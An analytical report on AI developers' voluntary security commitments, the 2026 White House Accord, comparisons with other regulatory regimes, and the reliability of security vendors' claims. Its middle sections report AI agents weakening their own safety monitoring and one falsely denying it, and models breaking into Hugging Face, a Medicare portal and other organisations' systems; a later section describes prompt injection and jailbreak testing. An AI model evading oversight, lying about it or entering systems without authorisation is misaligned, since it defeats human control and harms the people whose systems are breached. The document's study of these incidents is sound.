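Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept to the original wording. They asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for model weights, had a programme for detecting insider threats to them, and let only relevant staff access them. A company earned a point only if the researchers found a document it had published before the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the question described. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

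Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, compared with about half if they had guessed at random, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the question of whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams.

| Company | Overall score | Points for protecting weights |
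|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Google | 76.7% | 1 of 3 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0 |
| IBM | 53.3% | 0 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% each | 0 |
| Cohere | 43.4% | 0 |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% each | 0 |
| Apple | 13.3% | 0 |

The abstract gives an average score of 54 per cent, although the individual scores average about 52.5. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic mentioned an insider-risk programme. Companies averaged 34.4 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because each had an agreement that let the US AI Safety Institute test its models.

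The overall average slightly overstates how well the companies kept their promises. Their best result, 92.2 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got those points even though they made no models that generate either. Without the four labelling questions, the average falls below 50 per cent.

### What a zero means

A company could score zero because it doesn't protect its weights, because it protects them but doesn't say so, or because the researchers missed the document. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe exactly how they guard their weights, since the description would help a thief. The 17 per cent figure therefore measures what companies disclose, and their actual protection may be much better.

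But secrecy explains less than it might seem to, because at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each of the three questions about weights. A company can say that it has an insider-risk programme without revealing how to evade it. Some of the other zeros arose because the questions fit some companies poorly. Several of the 11 companies develop few models of their own, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect.

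The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is better evidence of broken promises, because a company has to publicise such a reward for it to work. Salesforce said it had kept this promise and pointed to its existing reward programme, but it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point.

A high score can also mislead. The researchers gave credit for what a company's documents described and could not check whether the company did it. They also awarded points for constructive steps even if the company's other conduct contradicted them. OpenAI scored 83.3 per cent because its documentation satisfied the researchers on 25 of 30 questions. About 18 months after the period they scored, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. None of the 30 questions covered whether a company could contain a model during testing.

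It is also hard to tell whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but doing so also helps them advertise. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments, had the six highest scores. That might show that industry bodies help, or only that the richest developers join them. To measure the promises' effect, a researcher would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

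### What happened to the promises after 2024

The most prominent change since then came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Earlier versions of its safety policy had said that it would stop training more capable models if it could not put the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Nine months later, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the statement's organisers cited the decision among their complaints.

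Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, and a country faces the same problem when only its companies bear the cost of a security rule. But the argument applies to any demanding promise that competitors haven't made, and it becomes most persuasive just when the promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly. A company may also still do what it no longer promises to do. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

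Most of what is known about OpenAI's record since 2024 comes from its own disclosures. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of those agents then falsely denied doing so. Other developers have made similar disclosures, including Anthropic, which has reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

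These disclosures count in the companies' favour because they are embarrassing and outsiders might never have learned of some of the incidents without them. But only the companies know how many incidents they left out, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI has more trouble with its agents than its competitors do or is just more candid.

A victim that depends on the company to disclose a breach may learn of it late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

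It isn't clear that the delay broke any promise. The 2023 commitment on sharing information, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, covers safety concerns, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It gives no deadline and doesn't mention telling a victim. OpenAI was much quicker in July. It notified Hugging Face within a day of realising that its models were responsible, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

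A mandatory reporting law might have shortened the wait, depending on its terms. Mitch and colleagues outline a regime for the United States that would require developers to report significant security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. That rule would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised what its agent had done. The report would also have gone to an American regulator, which would then have had to tell Australia.

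### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump calling the agreement "almost like a constitution, in a way". Trump published the two-page text on Truth Social. In Mascellino's summary, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish four layers of control:

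1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
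4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The Accord's signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Eleven of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first to sign the earlier promises in 2023. Three of the absent companies, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, scored higher than Nvidia on those promises, and Microsoft shared the top score for protecting weights.

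The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future promises be precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public verification. The Accord is better aimed because it addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models. It also provides for audits, which the White House neglected in 2023. But the auditors report to the company's board, and neither Mascellino nor The Straits Times mentions any duty to publish their findings. If researchers repeated the 2025 study, they might learn that a company had an auditor but not what the auditor concluded.

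The wording is still loose. The clause about "unintended" hacking fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it doesn't clearly cover a customer who deliberately uses an agent to hack someone else's network. Mascellino's description of the four layers doesn't mention the theft of model weights, the area where companies had scored worst.

The Accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

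A company that breaks its word could still face legal action, because American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that said it had hired an auditor and hadn't. It would be much harder to prove that a company lacked the "robust internal controls" that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the signatories had agreed to develop.

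Otherwise the main pressure would have to come from the White House. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members. The Straits Times also reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donations don't show that OpenAI would get lenient treatment, but they are a reason to prefer an enforcer that doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

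The Accord did acquire deadlines in December. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This order is odd because the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has to settle the minimum that the auditors should check. Auditors have also raised objections. Even so, the first deadline is precise enough to test, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

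The public can't judge whether companies have kept any promises they made under the voluntary framework for government review of frontier AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The White House had kept the framework confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish it.

### When organisations vouch for themselves

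AI companies have a short record, but other industries have decades of experience with unchecked promises. Mitch and colleagues say they compare seven American security regimes, although one of their tables lists eight. In two of these, the government at first mostly accepted what organisations said about themselves.

In the early years of HIPAA, the American law that protects health records, the health department relied mainly on self-assessments and seldom audited organisations without a complaint or a report of a breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department had a similar experience with contractors that vouched for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found contractors without multifactor authentication, which requires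 a second proof of identity besides a password. The department now requires many contractors to undergo an outside assessment before they can win certain work.

These organisations were under legal or contractual duties, and many still fell short. Purely voluntary promises are unlikely to do better without checks. However, HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, including small medical practices with no security staff. Some failed because they didn't understand the rules or couldn't afford to follow them. The leading AI developers have money and experts, so they are better able to comply and would have less excuse for failing.

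For years the electricity industry's reliability body, NERC, published grid standards that it could not enforce, and some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC asked Congress for stronger powers and got them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Amodei's calls for legislation are therefore less peculiar than his critics suggest, since an industry body that had run a voluntary scheme also concluded that legislation was needed.

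### Nuclear plants and payment cards

Rules can bind companies without coming from a government. For example, the card industry wrote PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, after widespread fraud. This contrasts with the regime for American nuclear plants.

| | Nuclear plants | Payment cards |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the public from a catastrophe | Stop fraud that starts with the least careful business |
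| Who writes the rules | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency | The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body |
| Who has to comply | Anyone operating a nuclear plant | Merchants, banks and payment processors |
| Who checks | Government inspectors, guided partly by operators' own reports | Outside assessors and automated scans, with questionnaires for many small merchants |
| What failure can cost | Fines, public notices, loss of the licence | Charges under contract, loss of the ability to take cards |

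A nuclear operator must join the scheme because it can't lawfully run its plant without a licence. It must report events that could compromise security, and the commission sends more inspectors where those events are serious or recur. The commission also publishes its enforcement actions. Before it imposes a rule, it estimates the costs and benefits and invites public comment, which gives operators some protection against pointless requirements.

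PCI DSS has 12 requirements, grouped under six goals. For example, businesses have to control access to their networks and map where card data goes. The standard can be this specific because shops and banks handle much the same kind of data. A business that can't follow a requirement as written may use another method if it shows that it achieves the same objective.

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard enforce the standard through contracts with the banks that process card payments, and those banks have contracts with the shops. A shop that ignores the standard may face charges from its bank and could eventually lose the ability to take cards. Mitch and colleagues don't describe these contracts. They write that even industry-led schemes depend on government-authorised powers for enforcement, and they give NERC and PCI DSS as examples. That is right for electricity but hard to accept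 for payment cards, because most enforcement there is through contracts, although a few American states have written the standard into law.

The card companies can enforce their rules because they control card payments, which most shops can't do without. Fraud also costs them and their banks money, so they have a reason to be strict. Nobody in AI security is in quite that position. Nvidia, which sells the chips, or the large cloud companies, which rent them out, could in principle refuse to supply a developer with poor security. But they would be turning away some of their best customers, and several cloud companies also develop models that compete with those customers' products. An industry scheme for AI would need either a supplier willing to turn such customers away or large buyers who insisted on a certificate.

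The nuclear regime doesn't fit AI neatly either. Inspectors know where every reactor is, and reactor designs change slowly, whereas an AI developer can train and release several models in a year. But frontier developers, like nuclear operators, are few, so a regulator could get to know each of them well, which the health department can't do with a million organisations.

### RAND's ratings of four options

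Mitch and colleagues use these comparisons to rate four ways of improving security at AI developers. They score each option on how well it minimises the burden on industry. The last column here reverses that score, so "high" means a heavy burden.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
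| Government authorisation for developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with help from government | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings follow from how much a company that fails can lose under each option. Under the first, a regulator could suspend a developer's operations or fine it. Fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million, plus $5 million for each day the problem continued, up to perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. Under the second, a developer could lose its federal customers, but one that didn't want such customers could ignore the scheme. An industry certifier could withdraw a certificate and publicise the reason, but developers might not join if its requirements were too strict, which would tend to keep the requirements mild.

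In the fourth option, companies choose their own practices and the government offers help, such as intelligence about attackers, penetration testing and staff vetting. The Accord falls between the last two options. Like certification, it calls for an outside auditor, but it has no agreed standard yet and no certificate that a company could lose.

These ratings are the judgements of Mitch and colleagues, who say there is too little public data on how secure the covered organisations are to establish which kind of regime produces the best security. They interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom worked at AI developers at the time, and the schemes they rated are hypothetical. They also rate the burden of industry certification inconsistently, as light in the summary but moderate in the fuller comparison later in the report.

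The order of the four options is more believable than any single rating, because compliance should be more likely when a company has more to lose. But the "high" rating for the government option holds only if the regulator has enough staff and covers the right companies. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 per cent, to 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. The AI regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch would sort developers by the computing power they use for training and let those in the lowest tier certify themselves. A developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with much less computing power could therefore face lighter checks, and in the lowest tier the regulator would again rely on the developer's word.

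## Can security vendors' advice be believed?

Few organisations have a regulator that will tell them how to secure their AI systems, so many ask the companies that sell the protection. Those vendors have a conflict of interest, because they gain when a customer believes that a threat is serious and that a product will stop it, whether or not that is true. This can distort their advice even if they don't lie, because a report containing only accurate statements can still leave readers worried about the wrong threat.

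### How honest advice can mislead

Vendors tend to study the threats that their own products address. For example, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) is about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but it also lists other kinds of attack that use AI. Its footnotes cite SlashNext, an anti-phishing company, on phishing emails; McAfee, which sells identity protection to consumers, on scams with cloned voices; and Okta, which sells login software, on password cracking. Each company may have described its threat accurately, but research on a threat that no product addresses is less likely to find a sponsor.

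A loose definition can make a number more alarming. The same paper asserts that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000 per cent since 2022. Its footnote cites a SlashNext press release, which reported a 1,265 per cent increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. Criminals wrote phishing emails for decades without AI, and many presumably still do, so some of the emails behind that figure may not be AI-generated.

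Vendors' surveys of customers and potential customers often measure worry. The security vendor CrowdStrike sponsored a survey of 1,100 security leaders, described in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). In it, 38 per cent of chief information security officers ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern, but the survey offered no evidence that such attacks were happening. These officers decide whether to buy CrowdStrike's products. Many also read vendors' reports, so the survey may partly have measured the effect of the industry's marketing.

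Vendors often recommend a remedy that they sell. Siegel and colleagues advise companies to use AI to quantify their cyber risks, citing a blog post by the company Safe Security. Safe sells a platform that does this, and two of the paper's four authors worked there.

Cheap fixes get less attention. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, whom Gooding quotes, says that real ransomware incidents point to criminals who steal passwords with malware and to victims without multifactor authentication, which many organisations can turn on in software they already own. Siegel and colleagues list compromised passwords and other login details among the basic weaknesses, but they recommend AI-driven automation to address them and never mention multifactor authentication in their advice to defenders.

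### How one false answer adds $5 billion

Estimates of the cost of cybercrime can be badly wrong even when nobody has an interest in the result. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* how a few survey answers can determine a national total.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people what they lost to cybercrime last year and use the answers to estimate the losses of 200 million adults. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so every dollar reported adds $200,000 to the estimate. If one person falsely reports a loss of $25,000, the national estimate rises by $5 billion.

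Underreported losses don't cancel out the false report, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Someone who lost $500 and reports nothing lowers the estimate by only $100 million, so it would take 50 such people to offset the one false report.

The problem gets worse when few people are victims. If 2 per cent of the population has lost money, a survey of 1,000 people will find about 20 victims. If their losses are distributed as unequally as American wealth, one person will account for about half of the total. Invented losses also distort the results. If 1 per cent of the population are victims and another 1 per cent invent losses, up to half of the reports will be false, and surveying more people will not lower that share.

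Victims may also be more willing to respond. If they are five times as likely as other people to do so, the survey will overestimate the number of victims almost fivefold. Florêncio and Herley think something like this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, which found ten times as many victims as three estimates that didn't rely on surveys (one of them their own). Another firm, Javelin, surveyed 4,000 people about identity theft, but only about three had been victims of phishing.

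A few bad answers can also distort a public agency's survey. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and discarded two suspicious answers that would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of losses, roughly tripling it. The commission caught them because somebody checked the largest answers. A vendor whose sales depend on the size of the problem has less reason to look for errors that exaggerate it.

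A vendor can also choose which estimate to quote. Florêncio and Herley found cybercrime estimates from a two-year period ranging from $560 million to $1 trillion, partly because nobody had said clearly what they were counting. The lowest figure came from a Cisco employee, and the highest from AT&T's chief security officer in testimony to the US Senate. Both companies sold security services, so commercial interest doesn't explain the gap by itself.

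Florêncio and Herley would ignore any survey that doesn't disclose its method, or that gives the average loss without the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. In the Gartner survey the median was $200 and the average $857, a sign that a few people accounted for most of the money. Both worked for Microsoft, which sells security products and could have used frightening figures in its marketing, so their scepticism deserves extra weight.

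They concluded that nobody should put any faith in the existing surveys. Adam Shostack, then a colleague, had written much the same in a book, but in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, a 2011 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he tried to find a small exception. Yes-or-no questions seem a reasonable one. One false answer among 1,100 changes a percentage by less than 0.1 points, so the CrowdStrike survey may be a decent measure of what security leaders feared, though not of how often the attacks occur.

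### The MIT Sloan paper on AI and ransomware

Siegel and colleagues' paper, dated 10 April 2025, has the subtitle "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". It came out through a cybersecurity programme that companies pay to join at MIT's Sloan business school. Its more exact claim is that "AI-enabled" groups carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83 per cent.

The paper labels eight groups as users of AI and counts every attack by those groups. It does not report checking whether the criminals used AI in any particular attack. This table gives the count for each group and the source the paper cites for it.

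| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Darktrace blog post on how it caught an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Halcyon page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point research on "AI-powered ransomware" |

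The eight numbers do add up to 2,272. But three quarters of those attacks belong to the four groups for which the paper cites CISA, and Gooding found that none of the agency's advisories mentions AI. The source for Akira is a forecast for the year after the attacks. The most relevant source is the one for FunkSec, which has the fewest attacks, about 3 per cent of the total.

The total is just as doubtful. The paper presents 2,811 as all recorded ransomware events, but a later table attributes exactly that many attacks in 2024 to just ten groups. These are the eight groups above plus Play and Medusa, and the table's heading calls all ten "AI Associated". So the 80.83 per cent appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups that the researchers had picked, and it can't be applied to ransomware in general. The paper also swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta between its text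 and its table, which doesn't affect the total, but a careful reviewer should have caught the error.

The paper's examples are no better. It calls the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks AI-powered. It also says that AI helped the REvil gang set its ransom demands, but Beaumont flatly denied this and said that none of the cited sources had claimed it. The paper credits Emotet with "AI-like features", although it had been out of action for years.

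The figure spread for about six months with little resistance. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in a security trade publication that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and rested on real-world data (*When Ransomware Meets AI*). In late October, Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote that he had laughed even harder at the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. By 31 October MIT had taken the paper offline. It also announced a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

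A more modest claim about criminals' use of AI would have held up. Gooding contrasts the paper with a 2025 report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found that criminals were using AI to write phishing emails, clone voices and sift stolen data. ENISA knew of ransomware-like programs that used AI, but only as demonstrations. The paper's failure does not show that AI attacks were a marketing invention. Less than nine months after MIT withdrew it, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and anyone who had dismissed the threat of AI attacks would have been poorly prepared.

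### Rules that would bring in customers

Vendors advise governments as well as customers. In CyberScoop's *Putting an end to the AI cyber responsibility turf wars*, Matt Keating and Malcolm Harkins call effective legislation on AI cybersecurity "a must". Keating heads AI security at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and Harkins is an executive at HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI models. They suggest that a law might one day require an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI system. They also say organisations that use AI should assess its risks and red-team it, and warn that most existing technology isn't equipped for AI security. Their employers could sell much of what they recommend. The article gives the two men's job titles but doesn't mention this.

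One test of such a proposal is whether it would still be worth adopting if no vendor could charge for it. The bill of materials does well. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used model, a hospital with such a list can quickly see whether it depends on that model. Developers could also compile the lists themselves. Compulsory red-teaming of every AI system does worse, because an attacker has very little to gain from a chatbot with no access to data or tools. A better law would require tests only of systems that can do damage and let companies use their own staff and free tools.

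Readers can also look for similar advice from people who wouldn't profit from it. The RAND researchers who compared American security regimes have no AI security product to sell, and they rated government-enforced standards highest for security. That supports Keating and Harkins's call for legislation, but doesn't show which services the legislation should require.

### The critics have products too

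The harshest attack on AI security vendors comes from Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks, describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. A vendor runs an automated red-teaming tool against a company's chatbot and shows the security chief that the bot can produce hate speech or bad advice. The alarmed chief asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail.

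Schulhoff objects that the tool would have succeeded anyway. Every current language model is vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection, so an automated attacker will always find prompts that work. If good and bad products both fail a test, a buyer can't tell from the failure which kind it has. The buyer would learn more from how long the attack took and what the attacker could do afterwards.

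He adds that vendors often test guardrails on fixed lists of prompts written to attack other models, whereas real attackers adapt to the defence they face. Independent tests can measure how much this difference matters.

His alternatives are mostly inexpensive. He thinks a company doesn't need to do anything about a chatbot that has no access to databases or tools. If the bot retrieves documents, the company should limit it to those the user is allowed to see, and if an agent runs code, the company should isolate that code from everything else. He sees a serious danger in an assistant that reads and sends email, because a message from a stranger could instruct it to forward the user's inbox. The national agencies, which don't sell guardrails or training, also strongly emphasize permissions in their advice on agents.

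But Schulhoff and his colleagues also sell courses on AI red-teaming, a certification exam, private red-teaming and advice for companies. His first recommendation is to hire an expert or retrain the security team, and he promotes his course alongside it. Companies that took his advice would move money from guardrails to training, and some of that money would go to him.

Some of his claims are also weaker than they sound. He writes that prompt injection and jailbreaking won't be a concern in 99 per cent of cases, but gives no data for the figure. He puts the number of possible prompts at a one followed by a million zeros, so a filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks still leaves more than anyone could test. That is true, but as a reader pointed out under the post, a con artist can also say an enormous number of things to a victim, and people still learn to resist. A company can't work out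 from the number of possible attacks how quickly a determined attacker will find one that works.

Schulhoff also made a mistake about CaMeL, a defence that works out which permissions a task needs before the AI reads anything untrustworthy. He claimed that it breaks down when an assistant has to both read and send email. In February 2026 he added a note saying that he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that this type of attack doesn't work against it. He deserves credit for correcting himself in public, but the error had made defences look more hopeless than they were.

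Other parts of the post run against his interests. He tells most companies that they don't have the problem he specialises in, and that red-teaming a model on its own makes no sense unless they are a frontier lab. Those parts deserve more trust than the advertisement for the course.

Firms that sell tests of other companies' guardrails have the opposite interest from the makers, since every failure they find gives customers a reason to buy more testing. If a tester also sells a competing guardrail, those failures help it sell that too. Makers can't solve this by hiring their own testers, who would have a different conflict of interest. But a tester can publish its prompts, the number of attempts and the product version so that anyone can rerun the test, and it can let the maker reply.

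Gooding is in a similar position. Her employer, Socket, sells security software, and her article on the MIT paper ends with an invitation to install it. Her criticism holds up because readers can check it against the paper.

### What only vendors can see

Despite these problems, nobody can study AI security properly without vendors. When a hacker asks ChatGPT for help with malware, OpenAI can see the request but a university can't. Much of what is publicly known about state-backed hackers' use of AI comes from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Siegel and colleagues relied on both companies for that part of their paper. A firm that investigates hundreds of break-ins a year also learns how intruders got in, which many victims would never reveal.

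Vendors' own data helped discredit the claim about ransomware. Gooding cites incident data from Mandiant and Sophos, which both sell security services, that pointed to stolen passwords and poor authentication as the usual ways attackers got in. Paul Jaramillo, who ran threat hunting at Sophos, joined the public criticism. A customer who ignored everything vendors said would have missed some of the best evidence against the 80 per cent figure.

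Sources other than vendors have shortcomings too. According to Florêncio and Herley, an executive at the insurer Chubb told a conference in 2010 that insurers had no data on expected losses from cybercrime. They also quote Ross Anderson and co-authors, who warned that police agencies, like vendors, may have reasons to report too much or too little. A vendor's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it carefully, but the claim may still be true.

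### A cryptography warning without the details

A claim is much harder to check when publishing the evidence would help attackers. In July 2026, outsiders could still examine what AI had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

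The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why the HAWK attack was easier to verify than the AES result. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, which is harder to confirm by running it. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to make sure that it proves the right statement.

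On 5 December the public got much less information. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in cryptography on which internet security depends, in the course of tests on unreleased models. Both companies added that the public faced no immediate danger and that the flaws did not extend to NIST's new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026) points out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the findings weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke the algorithms completely.

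Both companies had something to gain. A model that finds flaws in the internet's cryptography is impressive, and the statement also included an argument against slowing legitimate research of this kind. A slowdown would have restricted the companies' own work. Others gained too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cybersecurity stocks soared that week as investors tried to make sense of the warnings.

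But the two companies also took on a burden themselves by moving their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would probably not have stressed that there was no immediate threat.

The best reason to believe the companies came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that a new and valid discovery had been made. It concerned algorithms in current use and was unrelated to a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards that Anthropic had published that Monday. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery. The companies supplied some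 of the missing detail two days later, when they wrote that the US government's warning of 2 December, which Whitehouse had been discussing, referred to their work.

This is strong evidence that the discovery exists, because the NCSC doesn't sell AI models and, as part of a spy agency, might have preferred everyone to keep using weak cryptography. The evidence for the rest of the statement is weaker. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse's reported remarks don't show whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves. He also didn't confirm that two companies had made the finding separately. Without dates, outsiders can't rule out that news of one discovery prompted the other.

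Even when a threat is confirmed, organizations can disagree about how fast everyone should act. Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The US National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately. Whitehouse said that ordinary users will get the new protection without doing anything if they use reputable online services and devices that update automatically. Vendors' reports would be more useful if they mentioned fixes like that as readily as threats.

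### Making advice easier to check

Vendors can start by disclosing who paid for their research and who could veto it. The MIT paper's title page listed Safe Security as the employer of two authors, but Gooding complains that readers couldn't tell how MIT had funded or reviewed the work. Disclosure also does little unless readers act on it. Sivesind's article mentioned Safe's involvement but still repeated the 80.83 per cent figure.

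Releasing the data helps more. If Safe had published its list of attacks, with the evidence of AI use in each, a sceptic could have checked 20 at random in an afternoon. Vendors often can't reveal their customers' names, but they can remove the names or let an outside researcher inspect the records. A survey's sponsor can at least publish the questions, the number of victims behind each dollar figure, and the median.

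Outside confirmation is most valuable when the people confirming have their own evidence. A dozen news articles based on one press release are still one source. When findings must stay secret, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, a company can publish a hash of the document that describes them. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the document, and nobody can work backwards from a good one to the contents. When the company releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. The joint statement included no hash, so outsiders will find it harder to establish later what the companies knew in December.

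Vendors can also make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of them sell products that would help organisations prepare. The warning may well be right, but "months" is too vague to test, and the signatories could credit the defences if no attacks came. They could instead have predicted how many hospitals would lose services to such attacks by a given date.

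The two AI developers' promise to switch to post-quantum cryptography is easier to judge. It has a deadline, and outsiders can check part of it by using a web browser to see whether a site offers post-quantum encryption.

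## What independent tests of AI security products show

Some vendors make claims specific enough to test. The security company F5 (2026) announced in March that its AI Guardrails product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36 per cent, in a test by the laboratory SecureIQLab. Lakera has advertised that Lakera Guard, which now belongs to Check Point, wrongly flags as little as 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of harmless messages. That figure comes from Lakera's internal test, according to *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark from a competing vendor.

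Independent testers have usually measured worse results than vendors report, and sometimes far worse. But they have rarely tested the same version of a product against the same attacks as the vendor, so the gap doesn't prove that the vendor exaggerated.

### Seven products and 500 prompts

*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) identified 13 guardrails on the market, nine proprietary and four open-source. Only four of the nine proprietary providers offered a trial, and the published results cover three of their products plus the four open-source ones. Vendors may have had ordinary reasons for not helping two academics at the University of Edinburgh, but buyers, who already struggle to judge quality, learned nothing about the six proprietary products missing from the results.

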